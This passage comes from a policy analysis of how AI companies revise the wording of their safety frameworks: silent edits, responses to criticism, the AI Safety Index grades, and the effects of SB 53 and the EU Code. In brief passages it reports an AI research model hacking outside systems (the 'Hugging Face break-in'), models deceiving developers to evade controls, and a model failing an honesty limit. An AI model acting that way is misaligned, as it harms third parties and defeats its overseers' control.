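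The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides a text. If a developer rewrites a section containing ten promises without mentioning it, that can count as ten silent changes or as one. When Zhu counted by section and treated a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. The study also has no comparison group, so readers cannot tell from it whether 64 per cent is high or low for documents that companies revise under regulation.

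### Files that change without a new version

A change won't appear in the changelog if the developer replaces a file without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine such replacements by comparing current files with older copies, many of them from the Internet Archive, which saves web pages by date. Zhu also recorded a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. Anyone who later downloads a file with the same name can recalculate the code to see whether the contents have changed.

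Most of the replacements were harmless. OpenAI corrected punctuation, Google DeepMind fixed the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired garbled words. Meta's replacement was the exception, because two people who cite version 1.1 of its framework may be citing different promises. A developer can easily avoid this problem by adding a dated note to the file, as Google did when it corrected a link in its February 2025 framework.

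Anthropic's compliance framework includes a changelog covering four versions, but when Zhu collected the documents, the site that hosts them offered only the latest version. Readers therefore had no way to check the changes Anthropic listed. By contrast, all nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy remain available on Anthropic's policy page.

### Watchtower

The Midas Project, the watchdog that challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, runs a public tracker called Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Gallagher explains that it also covers apparent violations, which a changelog would never show because the policy text stays the same. For example, xAI released a coding model that failed the company's own honesty limit without revising the policy.

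Watchtower can also detect a new document that changes the importance of an old one. In December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published the separate compliance framework without editing its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher argues that this left the detailed commitments voluntary and made only vaguer ones legally binding. Comparing versions of the policy would not have revealed this.

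The tracker's weakness is that an advocacy group decides what to include and how to interpret it. Some entries are disputes over meaning, as in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. As Zhu notes, Watchtower does not define a measure or test the reliability of its judgements, so it cannot show how common unannounced changes are. It is more useful for finding cases to examine more closely.

Automated trackers involve less selection. Open Terms Archive, which records changes to online services' terms, has tracked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services since November 2025 and checks them twice a day. Such a system would detect a replaced safety framework within hours, but a person would still have to judge whether the edit mattered.

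### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. California and the European Union already require some explanation of revisions, but even a good explanation can leave out most of what changed. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits Anthropic with "extensive public reasoning" for version 3.0, but Anthropic's explanation does not mention 27 of the changes. An auditor who works only from the current text would treat the wording after those changes as the baseline.

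The work involved is a weak objection to the duty, at least for a large company. A list for version 3.0 would have had 86 entries, and Anthropic's account of that version already ran to more than 14,000 words. Who decides which changes are material is a harder question. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as "mostly clarificatory", while Zhu counted five material changes. A developer could comply in good faith and still leave out the changes that critics care about most.

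Zhu suggests that a redline alone would satisfy the duty. That seems too lenient, since the redline Zhu traced came with no statement of direction for two of its five material changes. Developers would do better to also publish a list that gives the direction of each change, which readers could check for omissions against the redline.

OpenAI will have an early chance to try this when it finishes the new Preparedness Framework that Constantin reported on in August 2026. In its twelve-item list for the previous revision, OpenAI fully announced 18 of the 42 material changes.

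## Does public criticism change the wording?

When a tracker such as Watchtower shows that a developer has changed a safety claim, the developer can choose to restore the old text, clarify the claim, strengthen it, hedge it, explain itself without changing anything, or stay silent. Developers have done all of these since 2025, sometimes in response to the same complaint.

| Response | Original text | Criticism | What the developer did |
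|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | Anthropic's web list of its 2023 White House commitments | The Midas Project notices that they have gone, March 2025 | Put them back by 28 August 2025 |
| Clarify | Anthropic's policy 3.0, 24 February 2026, without the promise to pause | Readers ask for clarity | Added in version 3.1, on 2 April, that it may still pause |
| Strengthen | Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025 | An expert calls the card "meager", April 2025 | Added a mention of outside testers on 28 April |
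| Hedge | xAI's numerical limit on lying, August 2025 | The Midas Project objects to how xAI applied it, by spring 2026 | Replaced the number with a judgement in June 2026 |
| Explain | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | The Midas Project alleges a breach over GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Called the wording "ambiguous" and left it alone |
| Stay silent | The same Gemini card | Reporters ask whether governments had tested the model, spring 2025 | Gave no answer until August |

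Only the first two rows show a developer publicly linking its edit to what critics or readers had said. Google and xAI made the other two edits after criticism, but the main evidence that the criticism played any part is that it came first.

### Anthropic's White House commitments

In July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies accepted voluntary commitments from the Biden administration, including security tests before release and work on watermarks for AI-generated content. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Anthropic listed them on a page where it tracked its voluntary pledges.

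In early March 2025, about six weeks into the Trump administration, the Midas Project noticed that the commitments had disappeared from the page. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the group's posts on X that this "isn't a change in substance" and that the company was "working on a fix". People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) interprets his reply as meaning that the deletion was unintentional, but in the words it quotes, Clark denies only that Anthropic had dropped the commitments. By 28 August, Anthropic (2025) listed them again, as the fourth of eight sets of pledges.

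Criticism very probably brought the entry back, because Clark answered the complaint directly and promised to fix the problem. Anthropic said it had never stopped following the commitments, so restoring the entry did not oblige it to do anything new. The commitments also did not depend on the web page. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in the September version for a second group of companies, states that the signatories intend the commitments to last until regulation covers substantially the same issues.

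Outsiders could learn little from the restored entry about how Anthropic was keeping the commitments. When Anthropic (2026) updated the page in July 2026, it named related pledges under most of its practices, from bug bounties to watermarking, but named the 2023 White House commitments under none of them.

### Two missing system cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. In May it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results that it promised to update periodically. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that the missing safety details had drawn criticism and that the hub included scores for GPT-4.1. The model scored 0.99 on a test of refusing unsafe requests and 0.40 on a test of short factual questions.

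The new page met part of the complaint. Its scores give a customer some idea of how often the model refuses or gets facts wrong, but they do not show whether it could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI called the results "a subset" of its evaluations. In the announcement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the company said it wanted to make safety performance easier to follow over time and to communicate "proactively", but did not mention GPT-4.1. A page like this could have been in preparation before the model came out, so the evidence shows only that the page followed the criticism.

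OpenAI later published safety results for GPT-5.1, an incremental update to GPT-5. One result showed that the version that reasons before answering had become worse at handling self-harm prompts that came with images. This was better disclosure than GPT-4.1 had received at launch, but nothing in the published results links the improvement to the earlier complaint.

A longer argument followed when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April the company told a reporter that a card was "forthcoming", and a week later Fortune (2025) reported that none had appeared. (OpenAI had also been weeks late with the card for Deep Research, its research agent.) Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. According to background notes by the campaign group PauseAI, Google added on 28 April that "third party external testers" had been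 involved, but did not name them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, which PauseAI's British branch released. TIME reports that the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and accused Google of setting "a dangerous precedent". Fortune (2025) reports that they called the delay a "failure to honour" Google's Seoul promises and "a troubling breach of trust". Google said it was keeping its commitments, and confirmed to TIME that it had not given the UK AI Security Institute access to the model before release.

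In its notes, PauseAI separates two charges that the headlines combined. The group thought the late model card broke only the "spirit" of the Seoul commitments, and Google could fairly reply that the pledge to report a model's capabilities sets no deadline. But the group thought Google had explicitly broken the commitment to explain the role of outsiders such as governments, because it didn't say whether any government had taken part in the tests. This second charge is stronger, and it is the one on which criticism produced some information, though not until August.

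Fortune's story cannot have prompted Google's promise of a card, because Google made the promise before the story appeared, although it did so in response to a reporter's question. The edit of 28 April closely fits the complaints, but it was about the smallest addition Google could have made. PauseAI found that none of the technical reports Google published over the next two months named the testers.

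### Google's pledge on weapons

Under pressure from thousands of employees who objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published AI principles in June 2018 that ruled out designing or deploying AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, executives wrote of global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Human rights groups protested, but Google did not restore the pledge.

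According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. A shared cause, such as government demand or commercial rivalry, is more likely than four separate changes of mind within about two years. Staff criticism helped create Google's promise when a single contract was at stake, but it had less influence once the whole industry was seeking defence work.

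### Telling criticism from other causes

The timing of a wording change is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is also the easiest to read too much into. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, and the date fits several explanations. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the change to the Pentagon's pressure campaign in its headline, and also noted that Anthropic had raised $30 billion that month at a $380 billion valuation. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* lists OpenAI's new $110 billion investment alongside it. Anthropic itself blamed competition from rivals, as Futurism reported.

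A company's stated reason for changing its wording helps to choose between possible explanations, especially when that reason is awkward for the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher, who quotes this, adds that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Few companies volunteer that their own rules tempted them to misjudge the evidence, so his account deserves more weight than a general appeal to flexibility. But companies also seldom credit critics, so a changelog that omits a complaint is weak evidence that the complaint had no effect.

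It also helps to check whether companies that nobody criticised made the same change. Suppose critics attack ten commitments and developers strengthen four of them within six months. If companies that weren't criticised strengthen one of ten similar commitments, criticism may account for the difference of 30 percentage points. If they also strengthen four, something other than criticism probably explains the changes.

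Nobody appears to have counted whether companies revise the wording of criticized safety framework commitments more often than that of others. Zhu's list of 710 commitments could support this comparison if somebody recorded which ones critics had singled out, and when. The estimate would still be rough, because critics tend to choose prominent commitments, which a company may be readier to revise anyway, and because companies read the complaints about their rivals and may change their own wording in response.

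OpenAI left its Preparedness Framework unchanged after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute in February 2026, although critics had identified the exact line they thought the company had broken. It announced a rewrite in August, soon after the Hugging Face break-in and its preliminary finding on Astra. The break-in and the finding explain the decision much better than the criticism does, though the dispute may have made the need for a rewrite easier to see.

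A company may also change its wording because of a coming release, in which case the edit appears just before the launch of a product that might not have met the old wording. Anthropic's change to its security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 fits that pattern, but an honest correction made while preparing for the launch would fit it too. New law is easier to identify as the cause when a company cites the rule it is following, as Microsoft did when it lengthened its review period.

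### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, has published four editions of its Index since November 2024, with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance.

The reviewers used 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June from published documents and a survey of the companies. They graded the companies against absolute standards rather than against each other. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or disagreement among the reviewers.

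| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

These grades are the judgements of informed critics. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, and Encode's Nathan Calvin had rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework. Some indicators also give companies credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. None of this makes the grades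 wrong, but a company could improve its score slightly without making any system safer.

The finding that attracted the most attention was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". All four companies did weaken their wording, but the finding groups together very different edits, from Anthropic's removal of an unconditional promise to Google's deletion of a sentence saying only that it "may" put work on hold.

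Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further and said that companies now plan to release models "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The published texts do not support that claim about companies in general. Meta, for instance, still promises not to release a high-risk model without strong evidence that its safeguards work.

The Future of Life Institute also pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. In every case, this support depended on other well-resourced companies stopping too, under terms everyone could verify. The statements left open what would trigger a pause and who would judge. The retreat from unilateral promises is therefore consistent with the calls for a joint pause, and both suggest that competition is the main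 reason for the new wording.

Mistral gave Axios the fullest reply, arguing that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to deploy the models and can build in their own controls. The argument has some merit, because a company that gives away its weights cannot monitor every user. But it does not explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it agreed at Seoul to publish. Meta wrote one while releasing open-weight models. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey.

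### Have companies rewritten their policies to suit the Index?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". His evidence was that more than half of the companies had taken part, after little or no interest at the start. But five of nine companies answered this survey, and five of eight had answered the previous one, according to Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. Axios gives no example of a company changing a policy because of a grade.

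A company that wanted a better grade would know from the institute's indicators and recommendations what to write. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, added two, and published recommendations for each company. It asked Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing and to adopt numerical thresholds. It asked Google to appoint an executive risk officer, and OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

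The institute also asked OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely, which matches the safety reviews OpenAI described in November 2026. But the Hugging Face break-in happened between the recommendation and the new practice, and it gave OpenAI a more pressing reason to check models before internal use. OpenAI had not yet rewritten the passage that lets its leaders make decisions without the advisory group.

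Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, published the same month as the Index, did not restore the company's promise to pause. Anthropic's slowdown in November came after its own finding on automated research, and that finding explains the slowdown better than a grade from the Index does.

Meta is the company most likely to have changed its wording in response to criticism. Kulp's headline in December 2025 named Meta among the companies with some of the worst grades, and four months later the company published a framework with a named risk officer and whistleblower protection, both of which the reviewers grade. However, the institute observed that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and Meta faced those deadlines regardless of its grade.

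Comparing companies inside and outside the Index cannot show that it changed anyone's wording, because there are too few companies and their revisions differ too much. Microsoft, which the institute does not grade, weakened more of its existing commitments than it strengthened in February 2026. Among the graded companies, Meta and Google each strengthened more than they weakened that April, but xAI weakened far more than it strengthened in June.

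### Do critics punish specific promises most?

Critics can prove that a company broke a safety promise only if the promise was specific. xAI set a numerical limit on lying, so a single published score was enough to make the case against it. The dispute over Google's Deep Think concerned a vaguer phrase and ended without a clear answer. The Midas Project would have had nothing to check if a company had set no threshold. xAI later removed the number, as one would expect if precise promises mostly cause trouble for the companies that make them.

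Similarly, the watchdog could notice that Anthropic had deleted the White House list because Anthropic kept a public page for tracking its pledges, whereas a signatory without such a page had nothing to delete. PauseAI's most serious charge against Google also depended on a commitment that Google had signed in Seoul. A company that hadn't signed could have been just as secretive about its testers without breaking a commitment.

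The Index does not entirely remove this incentive. xAI, which had published a framework containing at least one number, got a D in that area. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had published no framework, each got a D-, which the institute attributed largely to Chinese regulation. That one-step difference is a small reward for publishing a commitment that others can then accuse the company of breaking.

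There is also good evidence that criticism of broken promises does not always push developers towards vagueness. The reviewers gave their highest framework grade to Anthropic, which had published the most detailed policy, and they repeatedly asked companies to make thresholds measurable. Meta added a numerical definition of accelerating AI progress in April 2026, after a year in which watchdogs had criticised other companies for not meeting the exact wording of their commitments. Anthropic faced heavy criticism for dropping its promise to pause, yet in September it published the benchmark score it would expect from a model able to replace its research staff.

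AI developers may have moved towards vaguer wording more because precise promises constrain their business than because of what critics say about those promises. Karnofsky described pressure that arose inside Anthropic because crossing a threshold could have forced a damaging slowdown, and that pressure would have existed without any watchdog. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher recounts their argument that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Either criticism or business constraints could explain the clearest case, xAI's removal of its limit, because the company has never given a reason for it.

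The incentive also depends on the kind of critic. Journalists and people who complain to regulators usually need a broken promise to point to, but a reviewer who scores companies against a list of indicators can mark a company down for never making one. Mistral had no safety framework to violate, but it still ranked last in the Index.

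## What does the law do to the wording?

Critics can embarrass a developer that breaks a safety promise, and since 1 January 2026 California's attorney general has also been able to sue the developer. The new laws mostly add duties to the safety frameworks that developers were already publishing. Companies still write the text themselves, but they know that breaching some of it could now lead to a fine.

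### What the three texts require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. But SB 53 does not set a capability threshold or require any particular safeguard, so a company that promises less in its framework has fewer obligations under the law.

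SB 53 also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities need not break the law. The ban applies wherever the developer makes the statement, so a false claim in a blog post or a voluntary policy could break it too.

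New York's RAISE Act has much the same design. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out a way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

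| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; the European Commission could fine companies under the Act from August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Material change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Publish the new text and a justification | Give the AI Office the new text within five business days, with a changelog saying how and why it changed |
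| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

The European rules carry much larger penalties than California's but require less public disclosure. Developers send the full framework to the AI Office and may publish only a summary. California requires developers to publish the framework, though they can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

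California's maximum fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size. Gallagher compares it with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. A lawsuit would bring bad publicity and might force a company to hand over internal documents, and these effects could matter more than the fine.

### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026, no enforcement action under SB 53 was publicly known, and the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had not led to a public ruling. The Hugging Face break-in would have been a more dramatic test of the law, but Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover it.

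The definitions help explain why. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", but losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts only if this happens outside tests designed to bring out such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The same amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, thinks it was a mistake to leave out such a hack.

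California is now considering stricter rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which the governor's office released on 18 November, announces next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. About two weeks later, Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53, backed a bill to limit the pace of AI development. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls these limits "speed limits". If either effort succeeds, the state would start setting some of the standards that developers now set for themselves.

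Federal politicians have been trying to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on these laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so an act of Congress could make its binding commitments voluntary again, even if companies kept the same wording.

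Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless a rigorous federal system replaces them. Its June 2026 proposal would go well beyond SB 53 by requiring developers to show how they had reduced a defined set of catastrophic risks and to answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results" (Anthropic, 2026).

### A second set of documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In the announcement, Anthropic said the framework would serve "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy".

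OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says it designed "to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. The document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI continues to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where its practices go further than the law.

xAI kept a single document. On 30 December 2025 it replaced its Risk Management Framework with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", a name close to the "frontier AI framework" that SB 53 requires.

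When a company has two documents, SB 53 requires it to follow only the one that serves as its framework under the law. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the wording of the Preparedness Framework. A similar complaint today would have to show that OpenAI broke the Frontier Governance Framework or made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The second route is harder because of the good-faith exception. Neither route is well tested. Stelling (2025) notes in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework.

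A lawyer could argue that SB 53 also binds a company to its voluntary policy. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which describes the Responsible Scaling Policy quite well. But the law requires "a" framework, so a company that has clearly identified one document as its framework has a good counterargument.

### The same promise in two documents

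OpenAI's two frameworks differ in both directions.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm counts | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Included, but the approach "remains exploratory" and has no defined tiers |
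| Top level of hacking ability | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help | Almost the same |
| Response to the most dangerous models | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release if the remaining risk is too high, unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it |

The law made OpenAI cover more dangers. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and harmful manipulation now appears in the compliance document because the EU Code requires companies to assess it. Disasters also count at a much smaller scale. (OpenAI mentions only deaths in its figure of 50, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. But OpenAI introduces the figure with "including", so it does not exclude them.)

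The response to danger is weaker in the compliance document. In its section on safeguards, OpenAI does not commit to halting development. It says only that it "may" approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that it might refuse. Most of the document covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

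In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic planned to have its security programme audited and expected the audit to check, on a sample of controls, that they worked in practice. It also expected independent tests by "industry-renowned" experts who had won recognition in competitions. In July 2026, the company wrote in version 2 of its Frontier Compliance Framework that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". Zhu treats the second passage as what remains of the first.

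The compliance document uses a stronger verb, because "are regularly tested" describes a standing practice and "expect" does not, but it gives less detail. Under the earlier wording, an outsider could have asked Anthropic which controls it had sampled and what the testers had won, while almost any outside review would satisfy the new sentence. Anthropic dropped the detailed version from its voluntary policy in February 2026, so only the less detailed, legally binding promise remains.

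### Do enforceable promises become thinner?

Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, argues that Anthropic used the second document to minimise what the law could hold it to. She says the Frontier Compliance Framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic had designed it to be easy to follow.

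The law does create that incentive. The attorney general could accuse a company of breaking any promise it adds to its compliance framework, and SB 53 doesn't reward a more detailed framework. Parts of the EU Code also require little detail. METR's (2025) model framework, which marks which clauses come from the Code and which from SB 53, quotes the Code as requiring "a high-level description" of a company's processes. Microsoft is a clearer example of a company moving down to the legal minimum, since it cited regulatory obligations when it doubled the interval between reviews of its framework.

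xAI's framework suggests a similar effect. Its numerical limit on lying survived for six months in a document that SB 53 made binding. The vaguer wording that replaced it in June 2026 closely follows an instruction in the Code, which tells signatories to define criteria for accepting risks and apply them with a safety margin. Repeating the instruction shows that xAI knows what regulators expect, but does not tell a reader what its criteria are. xAI has not explained the change, so the link to the law is an inference from the wording and the date.

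Anthropic says the two documents have different purposes, and that the voluntary policy reflects what it believes best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the legal requirements. That is a sensible reason to keep both, because a careful company might stop publishing experimental ideas if every one in its voluntary policy became enforceable. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also said the law would ensure that developers' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improved or competition grew. Two months later it dropped its promise to pause. This was consistent with its earlier statement, which was about transparency, because it dropped the promise openly. But SB 53 gave the promise little protection because it was in the voluntary document.

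The removal of that promise also suggests that the law didn't cause all the thinning. Anthropic had already put the promise in a document it called voluntary, so fear of a fine for breaking a compliance framework doesn't explain the deletion well. Competition, which Anthropic cited, explains it better.

According to Gallagher's summary of his view, Dean Ball thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 does not prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best ones. He would rather have people who understand the technology take the lead. A law that had set the right biology test in 2023 would now require a test that almost every leading model passes. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, with companies designing their own practices and government bodies checking their claims.

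That approach depends on how well the companies are checked. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives only summaries of companies' assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Gallagher accepts that legislators probably should not write technical standards but objects to letting the regulated companies do it. She points to American accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the rules and a federal agency oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, under which governments would set the required outcomes and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Either arrangement would address Ball's objection to rules written by legislators, though AI has far fewer established measurements than accounting does.

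The ban on false statements also gives companies a reason to say less about danger. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* thought that staying silent in interviews and posts might be safer for a company than describing a catastrophic risk and being accused of getting it wrong. The good-faith exception reduces this worry, and a large developer can't avoid the subject anyway, because it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. A cautious lawyer is therefore more likely to change how the company describes the risk than to recommend silence. "We cannot rule out" is much harder to prove false than "the model lacks this ability", even when the company has good evidence for the stronger statement.

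### What developers tell investors

Companies face stricter liability when they sell shares to the public. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a material misstatement in the registration statement for its shares, including the prospectus, even if the mistake was honest. They can also sue if the company left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. SB 53, by contrast, excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Investors who sue over an ordinary blog post generally have to show that the company meant to deceive or was reckless.

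Anthropic gave investors a more specific statement than it gave readers of its safety pages. In July 2026, it promised on its public Transparency Hub to strengthen its security and deployment safeguards once its models crossed certain thresholds. In November, its prospectus told investors that it had crossed one of these, the threshold for automated research. Anthropic apparently didn't announce this separately on its policy page. The two statements don't conflict, because the Hub's text came first and makes a general promise. But someone who read only the safety pages could have missed the most important finding Anthropic had made under its safety commitments.

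Securities law plausibly explains the difference. A company selling shares would take a serious risk by withholding such a finding from buyers, but it can leave a general safety page unchanged for months.

Filings also contain many warnings that have little to do with a particular finding. In its annual report for the 2024 financial year, Microsoft told shareholders that methods of training AI may be flawed, that AI content may be inaccurate or harmful, and that poor practices by Microsoft or others could harm customers or society. Its description of Copilot as "AI built to help you get things done" mentions none of these risks. American law protects many forecasts from lawsuits if the company accompanies them with meaningful warnings, though not forecasts made in an initial public offering. Companies therefore have a reason to list every danger their lawyers can think of. Investors can't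 assume that the annual report is more candid than the product page, and they can learn little from a long list of dangers about how likely each one is.

A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors pursue a claim of this kind against Alphabet, Google's parent company. After discovering a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network, Alphabet had told them that its risks had not materially changed. A developer might face a similar claim if it warned investors that its models "could" break out of a test after one had already done so.

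Securities liability mainly affects specific statements of fact. It has less effect on general assurances, because American courts usually treat vague optimism as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. A sentence such as "we are committed to safety" therefore carries about as little legal risk in a prospectus as on a product page.

### What a justification leaves out

SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a reason for the change by a deadline. Outsiders can then check whether the company met the deadline and compare its explanation with later events. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers the explanation if it concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk, so inventing a reason could itself be a violation.

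The company does not have to say which sentences it changed or whether they became weaker, or keep the old version online. For example, in the changelog for version 1.1 of its compliance framework, in March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had revised the levels of risk in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". The entry gives a reason and identifies the section, but it does not show whether the revised levels are easier or harder to reach. Anthropic had withdrawn the earlier text by the time Zhu looked for it.

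SB 53 requires a company to justify a change but not to provide a changelog, which Anthropic does anyway. The changelog for version 2 includes the important edit. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research to match its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it had raised that threshold 16 days earlier. A company can therefore loosen its voluntary policy first and then make the same change to its binding one, as long as it gives a reason.

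The timing rule is weak too. SB 53 requires publication "within 30 days" of a change, with no advance notice. A developer could apparently weaken its framework, release a model under it the next day, and publish the new text and the reasons for the change four weeks later. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter because it requires publication by the date a change takes effect.

In Zhu's sample, developers left slightly more changes unidentified after SB 53 took effect than before, but eight revisions are too few to show that the law had any effect. Zhu counted 44 material changes in xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 and found no published account of them. If xAI meets the revenue test and the revision was material in the legal sense, the company owed the public a justification by 30 July. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and SB 53 does not define "material modification". The attorney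 general could settle that question by asking xAI for its reasons.

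## Do weaker words mean less safety or more honesty?

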